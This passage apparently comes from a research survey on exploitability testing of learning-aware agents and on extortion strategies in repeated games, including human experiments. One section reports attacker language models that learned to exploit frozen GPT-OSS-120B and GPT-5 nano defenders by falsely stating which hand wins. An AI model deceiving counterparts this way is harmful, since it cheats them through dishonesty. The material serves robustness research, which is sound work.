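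The evidence comes mostly from the prisoner's dilemma, and the two main studies of mixed pools share several authors. In both studies, the learning-aware agents that cooperated had trained together. They may have learned conventions that work only within their own pool, like the M-FOS agents that did well with each other and badly with Shaper. Pairing agents from separate pools, first frozen and then with further training, would show whether they also cooperate with learning-aware agents they did not train with.

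## Training an opponent against the finished agent

In the matches described so far, the co-players were rarely trained to find the agent's weaknesses. In an exploitability test, the tester freezes the agent, trains a new opponent solely against it to find those weaknesses, and compares the agent's payoff with its security level and with the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The agent's score should be compared with both the payoff for mutual cooperation, −1, and its security level, −2, which is also the payoff for mutual defection. An agent that always defects never scores below −2, but it gives no opponent a reason to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates ends at −3, because the attacker learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat in a long game, the attacker does best by cooperating, and both players average about −1.

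The attacker's payoff helps to explain the agent's:

| Agent's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About −1 | About −1 | Cooperation was the best reply the attacker found |
| About −2 | About −2 | Both defect, because the agent doesn't reward cooperation or the attacker failed to discover that it does |
| Between −2 and −1 | Above −1 | The attacker extorts the agent |
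| Below −2 | Above −2 | The agent would have earned more by always defecting |
| Above −1 | Below −1 | The agent extorts the attacker |

An extortionist can do very well on this test. In the worked example, the agent that returns 51% of cooperation earns −0.51, while its attacker can earn at most −1.98. The attacker would gain nothing by refusing to cooperate, because a frozen agent can't change its terms.

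An attacker that maximises its own payoff also won't lower that payoff to harm the agent. To check whether the agent keeps its security level against hostile opponents, the tester needs another attacker, whose reward is the negative of the agent's payoff.

### What the attacker can learn

In small games, the tester may not need to train an opponent. If the frozen agent chooses each move based only on the previous round, and the game has no fixed end, some deterministic strategy with the same memory is a best reply. Only 32 such strategies exist, because the attacker picks one of two moves in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Trying them all gives the attacker's exact maximum payoff.

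Agents with longer memories require a search, and they can have weaknesses that no naive learner would exploit. Suppose an agent reciprocates all cooperation until its co-player cooperates throughout a 100-round episode, then reciprocates only 51% of it for the rest of the trial. A naive learner soon cooperates fully and ends at −1.98. An attacker that defects once in every episode never triggers the switch, and both players average about −1.01. The attacker scores almost a point more per round than the naive learner because it appears not to have finished learning to cooperate. It needs a reward that covers the whole trial to discover this strategy, because the loss from full cooperation appears only in later episodes.

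### LOLA before and after a trained attack

Because LOLA learns during the match, the tester keeps LOLA's update rule fixed instead of its policy. The tester starts LOLA from new random parameters in each trial and trains the attacker over many trials.

When Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, they tested it without such an attacker. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When one switched to second-order LOLA, both did worse, with the switcher earning −1.17 and the other −1.14. The researchers also ran a round-robin tournament against four older algorithms: two kinds of Q-learning, policy hill-climbing, and WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

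Based on its second-order result, "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" claims that LOLA is robust against exploitation by "higher order gradient-based methods". The paper leaves attacks by global search to future work, but predicts that LOLA can be exploited in some way unless it is itself an equilibrium strategy.

Lu and colleagues later found that M-FOS exploits LOLA when a genetic algorithm trains it, but not when PPO does. The genetic algorithm is a global search, which makes random changes to a population of 2,048 policies and keeps the best. The table compares LOLA with two other defenders in the prisoner's dilemma, with the defender's average payoff first:

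| Defender | Against the PPO attacker | Against the genetic-algorithm attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −2.14, −0.51 | −1.69, −0.75 |
| LOLA | −1.02, −1.03 | −2.09, −0.73 |
| M-MAML | −1.52, −0.84 | −1.86, −0.67 |

A tester who used only PPO would have concluded that LOLA resists exploitation and a naive learner doesn't. The genetic algorithm's results reverse that order. LOLA's worst result was −2.09, only 0.05 above the naive learner's worst and slightly below what constant defection would have guaranteed. By the earlier formulas, LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds and its attacker in 36%.

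The original claim still stands because it was about gradient-based methods, not global search. But the evidence for it was limited to a single higher-order opponent at one step size.

The same data show why a tournament is a less direct test of robustness. Without M-FOS, LOLA averages −1.14 against the three remaining entrants (including a copy of itself), M-MAML −1.19 and the naive learner −1.59. LOLA ranks first, with a worst result of −1.30. None of those opponents had trained to beat LOLA, so the tournament gave no sign that its score could fall to −2.09. Among the three defenders, M-MAML had the best worst-case score.

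LOLA's look-ahead gave it little protection in matching pennies either, where M-FOS earned 0.19 per round against LOLA and 0.20 against a naive learner. In Chicken, an M-FOS agent that could choose its starting policy pushed LOLA's payoff half a point below its security level.

### The extorted in-context learner

Weis and colleagues tested exploitability by freezing an agent that adapts within an episode and training new agents to extort it. They did this with both of their training methods, A2C and predictive policy improvement, using the same method for attacker and defender each time. The attacker averaged about 1.25 with A2C and about 0.9 with predictive policy improvement, on a scale where mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection 0. The researchers could not tell whether the predictive policy improvement defender was harder to exploit or the A2C attacker was better. They also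 suspect that the A2C attacker found a more complex adversarial strategy than ordinary extortion. Pairing each attacker method with each defender would help separate these explanations.

The two scores also put different limits on the defender's reward. With these payoffs, twice either player's average plus the other's can't exceed 3, so when the attacker averages 1.25, the defender gets at most 0.5. When the attacker averages 0.9, the defender could get as much as 1.05, which is more than mutual cooperation pays, so that score alone would not establish extortion. The evidence for extortion comes from the paper's charts, which plot both players' rewards.

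The defenders had trained only against fixed strategies, so they had never met an opponent that tried to influence them.

### COALA-PG and M-FOS

The match between COALA-PG and M-FOS is a different kind of test, because Meulemans and colleagues trained the two agents together and froze neither. Both came to cooperate in most rounds. They conclude that COALA-PG shaped M-FOS into cooperation.

This is evidence that COALA-PG can lead another learning-aware agent to cooperate. It is weaker evidence that a finished COALA-PG agent resists exploitation, because that agent could respond whenever M-FOS found an advantage. To test that, someone would have to freeze the COALA-PG agent and continue training M-FOS against it alone.

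The researchers left LOLA out because only COALA-PG could have observed its opponent's learning. That asymmetry makes the match an unfair comparison of the two methods, but a test of exploitability requires it.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

Two recent papers make resistance to exploitation an explicit aim. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. The advantage of a move is how much more the player went on to earn than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

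A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (sum of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k) over earlier rounds k)

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the term reinforces moves that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the opponent. This encourages reciprocity.

The main attacks took place in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. After exchanging one message each, the players simultaneously state how many coins they want, and if the claims add up to more than ten, each player gets a share proportional to their claim. If the player with the winning hand always takes all the coins, both players average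 50 points per round. A player that always claims ten gets at least five coins, worth 27.5 points on average. No strategy can guarantee more, because the other player may also always claim ten, so 27.5 is the security level.

The attackers were new copies of the Qwen model, trained with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method for language models, to raise only their own reward. They faced three frozen defenders:

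- **GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort (three runs):** after about 50 training steps, the attackers began to exploit it. They sometimes misstated the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up coins.
- **GPT-5 nano, also at low effort (one run):** the attacker began to exploit it after about 150 steps, again by misrepresenting which hand wins.
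- **Agents trained with Advantage Alignment (eight runs):** the attackers learned to cooperate and did not earn more than the defenders.

The failed attacks are more informative because the successful ones show that the attackers could find an easy exploit in this game when one existed. But all the attackers were ordinary learners that didn't try to shape the defender. An attack on an Advantage Alignment agent took only about 12 hours on one processor, compared with 48 hours to train the agent for Trust-and-Split and 56 for an attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Hours are a poor measure of training steps when the models differ in size, but a longer attack would be a more convincing test.

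Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no worst-case guarantee and that two of their eight training runs produced greedy agents. If each of the eight attacks faced a different agent, the average score combines attacks on reciprocating agents with attacks on greedy ones, and an attacker has no reason to cooperate with a greedy agent. A separate score for each attack would show whether the attackers cooperated fully with the other six agents.

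The agents also played opponents that had already learned to be greedy. The agents averaged 26.2, slightly below the security level, and the opponents averaged 30.0. Unconditional cooperators, trained to maximise the total reward, averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6. Reciprocity therefore prevented most, but not all, of the loss.

### A switch between cooperation and punishment

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that switches between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. The agent learns a Q-function, which estimates its own future reward from a pair of moves, and a model that predicts the opponent's response. It swaps the two players' roles in its Q-function to get a rough estimate of how well the opponent will do. The cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected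 reward, and the defecting policy subtracts it.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much less reward it gets from the opponent's moves than it would get from a cooperative opponent's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation.

The outside opponent was always a PPO learner that maximised its own reward. The table gives results for the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 points for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

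| Game | Cooperative policy only: agent, PPO | Two PPO learners, total | Frozen switching agent and PPO, total | Learning switching agent and PPO, total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7, 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9, 3.8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4.9, 8.5 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Without the switch, PPO pushed the agent below its security level of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. With the switch, the total of 5.99 means both players cooperated in at least 99% of rounds, so neither can have exploited the other much. The total of 16.8 in the traveler's dilemma does not show how the players divided it.

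The frozen version is an exploitability test with a naive attacker. Morri and colleagues chose PPO because pairs of PPO learners had earned the lowest totals, which made PPO the hardest opponent to steer towards cooperation. That doesn't make it the best at exploiting the agent. A stronger attacker might exploit the switch itself, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the agent tolerates n defections before it punishes for K rounds. With payoffs of 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, an attacker that always defects averages

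(4n + K) / (n + K)

This exceeds 3 whenever n is more than 2K. The agent would then average less than 1, because it earns nothing during the n rounds. Even with a stricter threshold, an attacker with enough memory could defect n − 1 times without punishment. The PPO results suggest that constant defection did not benefit the attacker at the settings used, but they don't rule out more selective attacks.

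In CleanUp-lite, the switching agent and PPO earned a total of 16, compared with 18 for the purely cooperative agent and PPO, and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small relative to the spread between runs. The paper gives apples and cleaning only for the PPO player in these matches, so the results don't show whether the switch protected the agent's own reward.

### A recipe for the test

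The attackers should range from simple learners to shaping agents, because each kind can find different weaknesses:

| Attacker | Reward | Weakness it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner that sees the last pair of moves | Own payoff in the episode | Cooperation that doesn't depend on the attacker's behaviour |
| Recurrent network with memory of the episode | Own payoff in the episode | Late or predictable punishment; no response to a final defection |
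| Shaping agent with memory of the trial | Own payoff over the trial | Errors in how the agent tracks or influences learning |
| Recurrent network with memory of the trial | The agent's payoff, with the sign reversed | Losses below the security level |

The procedure is then as follows:

1. Freeze the agent's parameters, but let it use its memory as it would in deployment. If the agent learns during play, keep its learning rule fixed instead.
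2. Try each attacker first on a defender with a known weakness. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3/1/5/0, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round, which averages 3.2. An attacker that settles at 3.0 is too weak.
3. Train each type of attacker with at least two algorithms, such as PPO and a genetic algorithm. Give each run at least as many games as the agent had in its own training, and continue while the attacker's reward is still rising.
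4. Restart each attack at least ten times. Begin some runs from random policies and others from defection, tit-for-tat or an attacker that succeeded against an earlier version of the agent.
5. Select the most damaging attacker, then measure both players' payoffs again in new games.
6. Repeat the test on several agents from separate training runs, and report each one's worst result.

If all ten restarts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit is 63% after three failures and about 10% after thirty. These figures apply only to repeated runs of the same attack, not to a different type of attacker.

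The main score should be the agent's lowest payoff in any attack, reported alongside its security level and the mutual-cooperation payoff. The report should also give the highest payoff any attacker achieved, which may come from a different run.

When no attack succeeds, a tester can report only which attacks were tried and how they did. For example, a tester might write: "In 80 attacks of four types, each trained on as many games as the agent, no attacker averaged more than −0.97 and the agent never averaged less than −1.06." Claiming that the agent cannot be exploited requires a proof or a complete search, such as the one over 32 strategies. If the developer later adds the attackers to the agent's training, the next test needs new attackers.

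## Extortion against people and against strategies that refuse it

A frozen extortionist does well in an exploitability test because its attacker can't get better terms by refusing. Outside such a test, the extortionist may still be learning, or its developer may replace it if it earns too little. A co-player that understands this has a reason to refuse terms that a naive learner would accept.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of co-player. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the extorter's strategy. A naive learner is an evolutionary player. A player with a "theory of mind" recognises that the extorter may change its strategy in response to what the player does. Press and Dyson argue that for such a player the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either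 accepts or leaves both with nothing.

### What refusal costs each side

In the worked example, if the co-player refuses the offer c = 0.51, it loses 0.02 per round and the shaping agent loses 1.49. The naive learner's gradient accounts only for its own loss of 0.02, so the learner accepts.

Suppose 100 rounds remain and a co-player that looks ahead defects for the first 20, losing 0.4 points in total. If the shaping agent then raises c to 0.75, the co-player earns −1.5 per round instead of −1.98, a gain of 38.4 points over the other 80 rounds. Defecting is worthwhile if the chance of such a concession is above about 1%. With only 21 rounds left, the same 20 rounds of defection could gain at most 0.48 points, so the co-player would have to be about 83% sure of the concession.

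The co-player loses least by refusing greedy offers. When it refuses, it loses 2c − 1 per round and the shaping agent loses 2 − c. At c = 0.75 they lose 0.5 and 1.25 respectively, and at c = 1 each loses 1.

Holding out fails if the extorter cannot change, as when Press and Dyson's extorter fixes a strategy and stops paying attention to the game. A shaping agent with frozen parameters may still respond to refusal through its memory, like the agent in the previous section that stayed generous towards an attacker that defected once in every episode.

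Zero-determinant strategies can also fix the co-player's long-run score at any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, whatever the co-player does. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a published discussion of the original paper, Press describes a treaty that two players who both know about these strategies could make. Each player sets the other's score to the mutual-cooperation payoff. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither can gain by cheating, because neither controls its own score.

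### People who did not know they were playing a program

Unlike naive learners, human players can reason about their opponent. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired 60 first-year biology students at two German universities with computer programs that each played a fixed zero-determinant strategy for 60 rounds. The payoffs were €0.30 each for mutual cooperation, €0.10 each for mutual defection, €0.50 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator.

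The strongly extortionate program enforced an extortion factor of 3, and the mildly extortionate one a factor of 1.5. The generous programs reversed the inequality: whenever the pair fell short of mutual cooperation, the program lost 3 or 1.5 times as much as the participant. Average payoffs per round were:

| Program | Participants | Program's payoff | Participant's payoff | Program's payoff if the participant always cooperated |
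|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 | €0.13 | €0.373 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 | €0.17 | €0.331 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 | €0.26 | €0.300 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 | €0.28 | €0.300 |

The participants' payoffs are estimates. Those for the strong programs come from average earnings minus the €10 attendance fee, and those for the mild programs come from the payoff relation that each program enforces. The last column gives the theoretical values for a long game.

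Both extortionate programs outscored the participants they played against but earned less than the generous programs. Participants cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with an extortionate program and 67.7% with a generous one. In the last ten rounds, a third of participants facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous one.

Refusing extortion cost both sides money. When participants reduced their cooperation with the strong extortioner by ten percentage points, the program lost about €0.029 per round, 2.6 times the €0.011 that participants lost. In the worked example the ratio is about 75, so a person who refused an agent like that would lose far less relative to the agent. Some trained agents push naive learners below their security level, and a person who switched to constant defection against those agents would earn more.

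Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a concern for fairness, because the two kinds of program offered similar incentives to cooperate. In a long game, a participant who switched from constant defection to constant cooperation would gain about €0.09 per round against the strong extortioner and €0.08 against the strongly generous program. More than half of the participants also said that equality had affected their decisions.

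However, people could produce much of the same pattern by simply copying the program's last move, without judging fairness. Across all treatments, they cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The extortioners began by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so someone who only copied them would get stuck in mutual defection. The generous programs began by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, so the same person would end up in mutual cooperation.

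Participants may also have been trying to bargain. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, reports that participants were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds". They could reasonably have believed that their opponent was a person who might offer better terms, since they had no way to know it was a program that could not.

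### Longer games and a known program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies against 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. The eight treatments, with 32 students each, combined the two strategies with two game lengths, 60 or 500 rounds, and two descriptions of the opponent. The experimenters told half of the students that they faced "a fixed computer program" and the rest only that they faced a fixed opponent.

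| Rounds | Told about the program? | Program with the higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

On the 3/1/5/0 payoff scale, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round in the 500-round games with informed participants, while the generous program averaged 2.26. Participants' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The payoff relations that the programs enforce imply that participants averaged about 1.65 per round over the whole game with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program.

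The 60-round treatment without information reproduced the German result, so differences between the two groups of students probably don't explain why the studies disagree. Extending the game to 500 rounds did not help the extortioner when participants did not know about the program, as they cooperated with it less and less. When participants did know, the extortioner still gained no advantage over the generous program in 60 rounds.

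Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to learn how a randomising strategy rewards them. The second point is plausible for this extortioner, because when someone tries cooperating once after mutual defection, the program rewards the attempt by cooperating in the next round only 54% of the time.

But participants who read the words "fixed computer program" learned both that the opponent was a machine and that it would not change. Knowing that it would not change makes holding out pointless even for someone who cares only about money. "Fixed opponent" is more ambiguous, because it could mean the same opponent throughout. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding one treatment with a program that participants know can learn, and another with a person who has visibly committed to a fixed rule.

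### When people do the extorting

A human extorter can respond to refusal but may not want to. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had people play 49 rounds with each other. In some treatments, a €10 bonus rewarded competitiveness. The co-players of extortionate players often defected, at a cost to themselves, but the extorters did not give in and were no more likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Excluding the bonus, the extorters earned less than generous players did in the treatment that offered no bonus, but with the bonus included, extortion was profitable.

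The bonus probably explains why refusal failed. It gave the extorters a reason to value their lead over the co-player as well as their payoff from the game, and refusal reduces that payoff without removing the lead.

Unequal power can also make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) compared 13 extortionate players with 16 others in the same position of power. The extortionate players earned 27.1 cents and the others 22.1 cents. The weaker co-players earned 16.1 cents when paired with an extortionate player and 22.1 cents when paired with one of the others.

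Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the structure of the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort their co-players but succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies were part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts only caused cooperation to break down.

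### Unbending strategies

Even an extorter that adapts may not improve its terms if the co-player always refuses them. In the worked example, if the co-player always defects, the shaping agent earns −2 at every value of c, so its gradient with respect to c is zero. If the co-player instead cooperates in a share of rounds equal to c, the shaping agent earns −2 + (2 − c)c, which is −1.24 at c = 0.51, −1.06 at c = 0.75 and −1 at c = 1. A shaping agent that follows this gradient becomes steadily more generous. To change the extorter's terms, the co-player has to refuse only some of the time, and less often as the terms improve.

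Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified fixed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that have this effect, and called them unbending. Their definition concerns a co-player that uses zero-determinant extortion, which has two adjustable numbers. One is the extortion factor χ. The other, φ, scales the extorter's probabilities of cooperating without changing χ. A strategy is unbending if

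- the extorter's average payoff does not depend on φ, and
- the extorter's average payoff falls whenever χ rises.

An extorter that wants to maximise its own payoff must then lower χ towards 1, where both players earn the same.

Generous zero-determinant strategies, including the two that Hilbe and colleagues used, are unbending. Suppose the generous player always falls κ times as far below the mutual-cooperation payoff, R, as its co-player does. The extorter imposes its own relation at the same time, and only one pair of payoffs satisfies both. With P as the payoff for mutual defection, the extorter earns

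[P(χ − 1) + Rχ(κ − 1)] / (χκ − 1)

With R = 3, P = 1 and κ = 2, the formula and the generous player's relation give:

| Extortion factor χ | Extorter against the generous player | Generous player | Extorter against constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 4.13 |

A greedier extorter scores higher against a co-player that always cooperates, but lower against the generous player. It defects more often after mutual cooperation, and the generous player sometimes defects in response, so the two spend less time cooperating.

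While it resists at χ = 3, the unbending player earns 1.40, although it could earn 1.91 by cooperating fully. The extorter loses three times as much from this refusal, earning 2.20 instead of 3.73. A naive learner that started with the unbending strategy would follow its own gradient away from it.

Tit-for-tat is a limiting case with κ = 1. Against it, an extorter earns 1 at every χ above 1, because the pair ends in mutual defection. Like constant defection, tit-for-tat makes extortion unprofitable but doesn't reward a small move towards fairness.

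Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. It is unbending only if the two players together earn less when one defects and the other cooperates than when both defect. None of the main shaping studies uses payoffs that meet this condition.

### What the extorter has to be like

These results depend on several assumptions about the extorter and its co-player:

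- **The extorter cares about its own payoff.** At χ = 3 it still outscores the generous player by 0.8 points, so an extorter that only wants to win the match has no reason to change.
- **The extorter adjusts its demand.** In the main analysis, it always plays an extortionate zero-determinant strategy and learns only how much to demand.
- **The extorter learns slowly.** Average payoffs have to settle before it changes χ again.
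- **The unbending player holds firm.** If it also adapts, it may give in first.

Chen and Fu relaxed the second assumption in a simplified prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the co-player 4. They let the adapting player choose any probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates, and any probability after the co-player defects. Against generous zero-determinant strategies, it learned from every starting point to always return cooperation. Against some other unbending strategies, it learned this from some starting points, but from others it learned to always defect. So an unbending strategy does not guarantee fairness when the opponent can do more than adjust its demand.

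In further models where both players adapt, unbending players could still enforce cooperation, even when they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending.

An extorter that has to estimate its gradient from play may learn very slowly. In the numerical case, the slope of its payoff with respect to χ is −0.08 at χ = 3, but only −0.006 at χ = 10. The gradient toward fairness is therefore weakest for the greediest extorters, and sampling noise could easily hide it.

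Chen and Fu acknowledge that players may struggle to recognise extortion by an unfamiliar opponent, and that people may stop resisting too soon.

### Trained shaping agents with people

The extortioners in the experiments by Hilbe and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues were fixed programs that based each move only on the previous round. Chen and Fu's were mathematical models. A trained shaping agent can also make its terms worse for the other player during a trial. People might find this harder to detect than constant extortion, or might react more strongly to it.

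Of the eight shaping studies compared earlier, only the one by Balaguer and colleagues included a test with people. That test used a resource-sharing game, and it doesn't show whether people would accept the extortion that agents learn by playing against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

Trial length limits which agents could be tested against people. Shaper's trials in the matrix prisoner's dilemma last 10,000 rounds, 20 times as long as the longest human experiment above. The trials of Meulemans and colleagues last 200 rounds and those of Garcia Segura and colleagues last 100, so people could play them in full.

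An experiment with people should pair them with the frozen shaping agent, a fixed extortioner and a generous program, and tell some participants that their opponent is fixed and others that it can learn. If the shaping agent earns less than the fixed extortioner from the same kind of participants, its training on naive learners has not prepared it for people. Participants should also say whether they expected their refusals to change the opponent's behaviour, because payoffs alone don't show whether they refused as a way of bargaining or because they disliked unfair terms.
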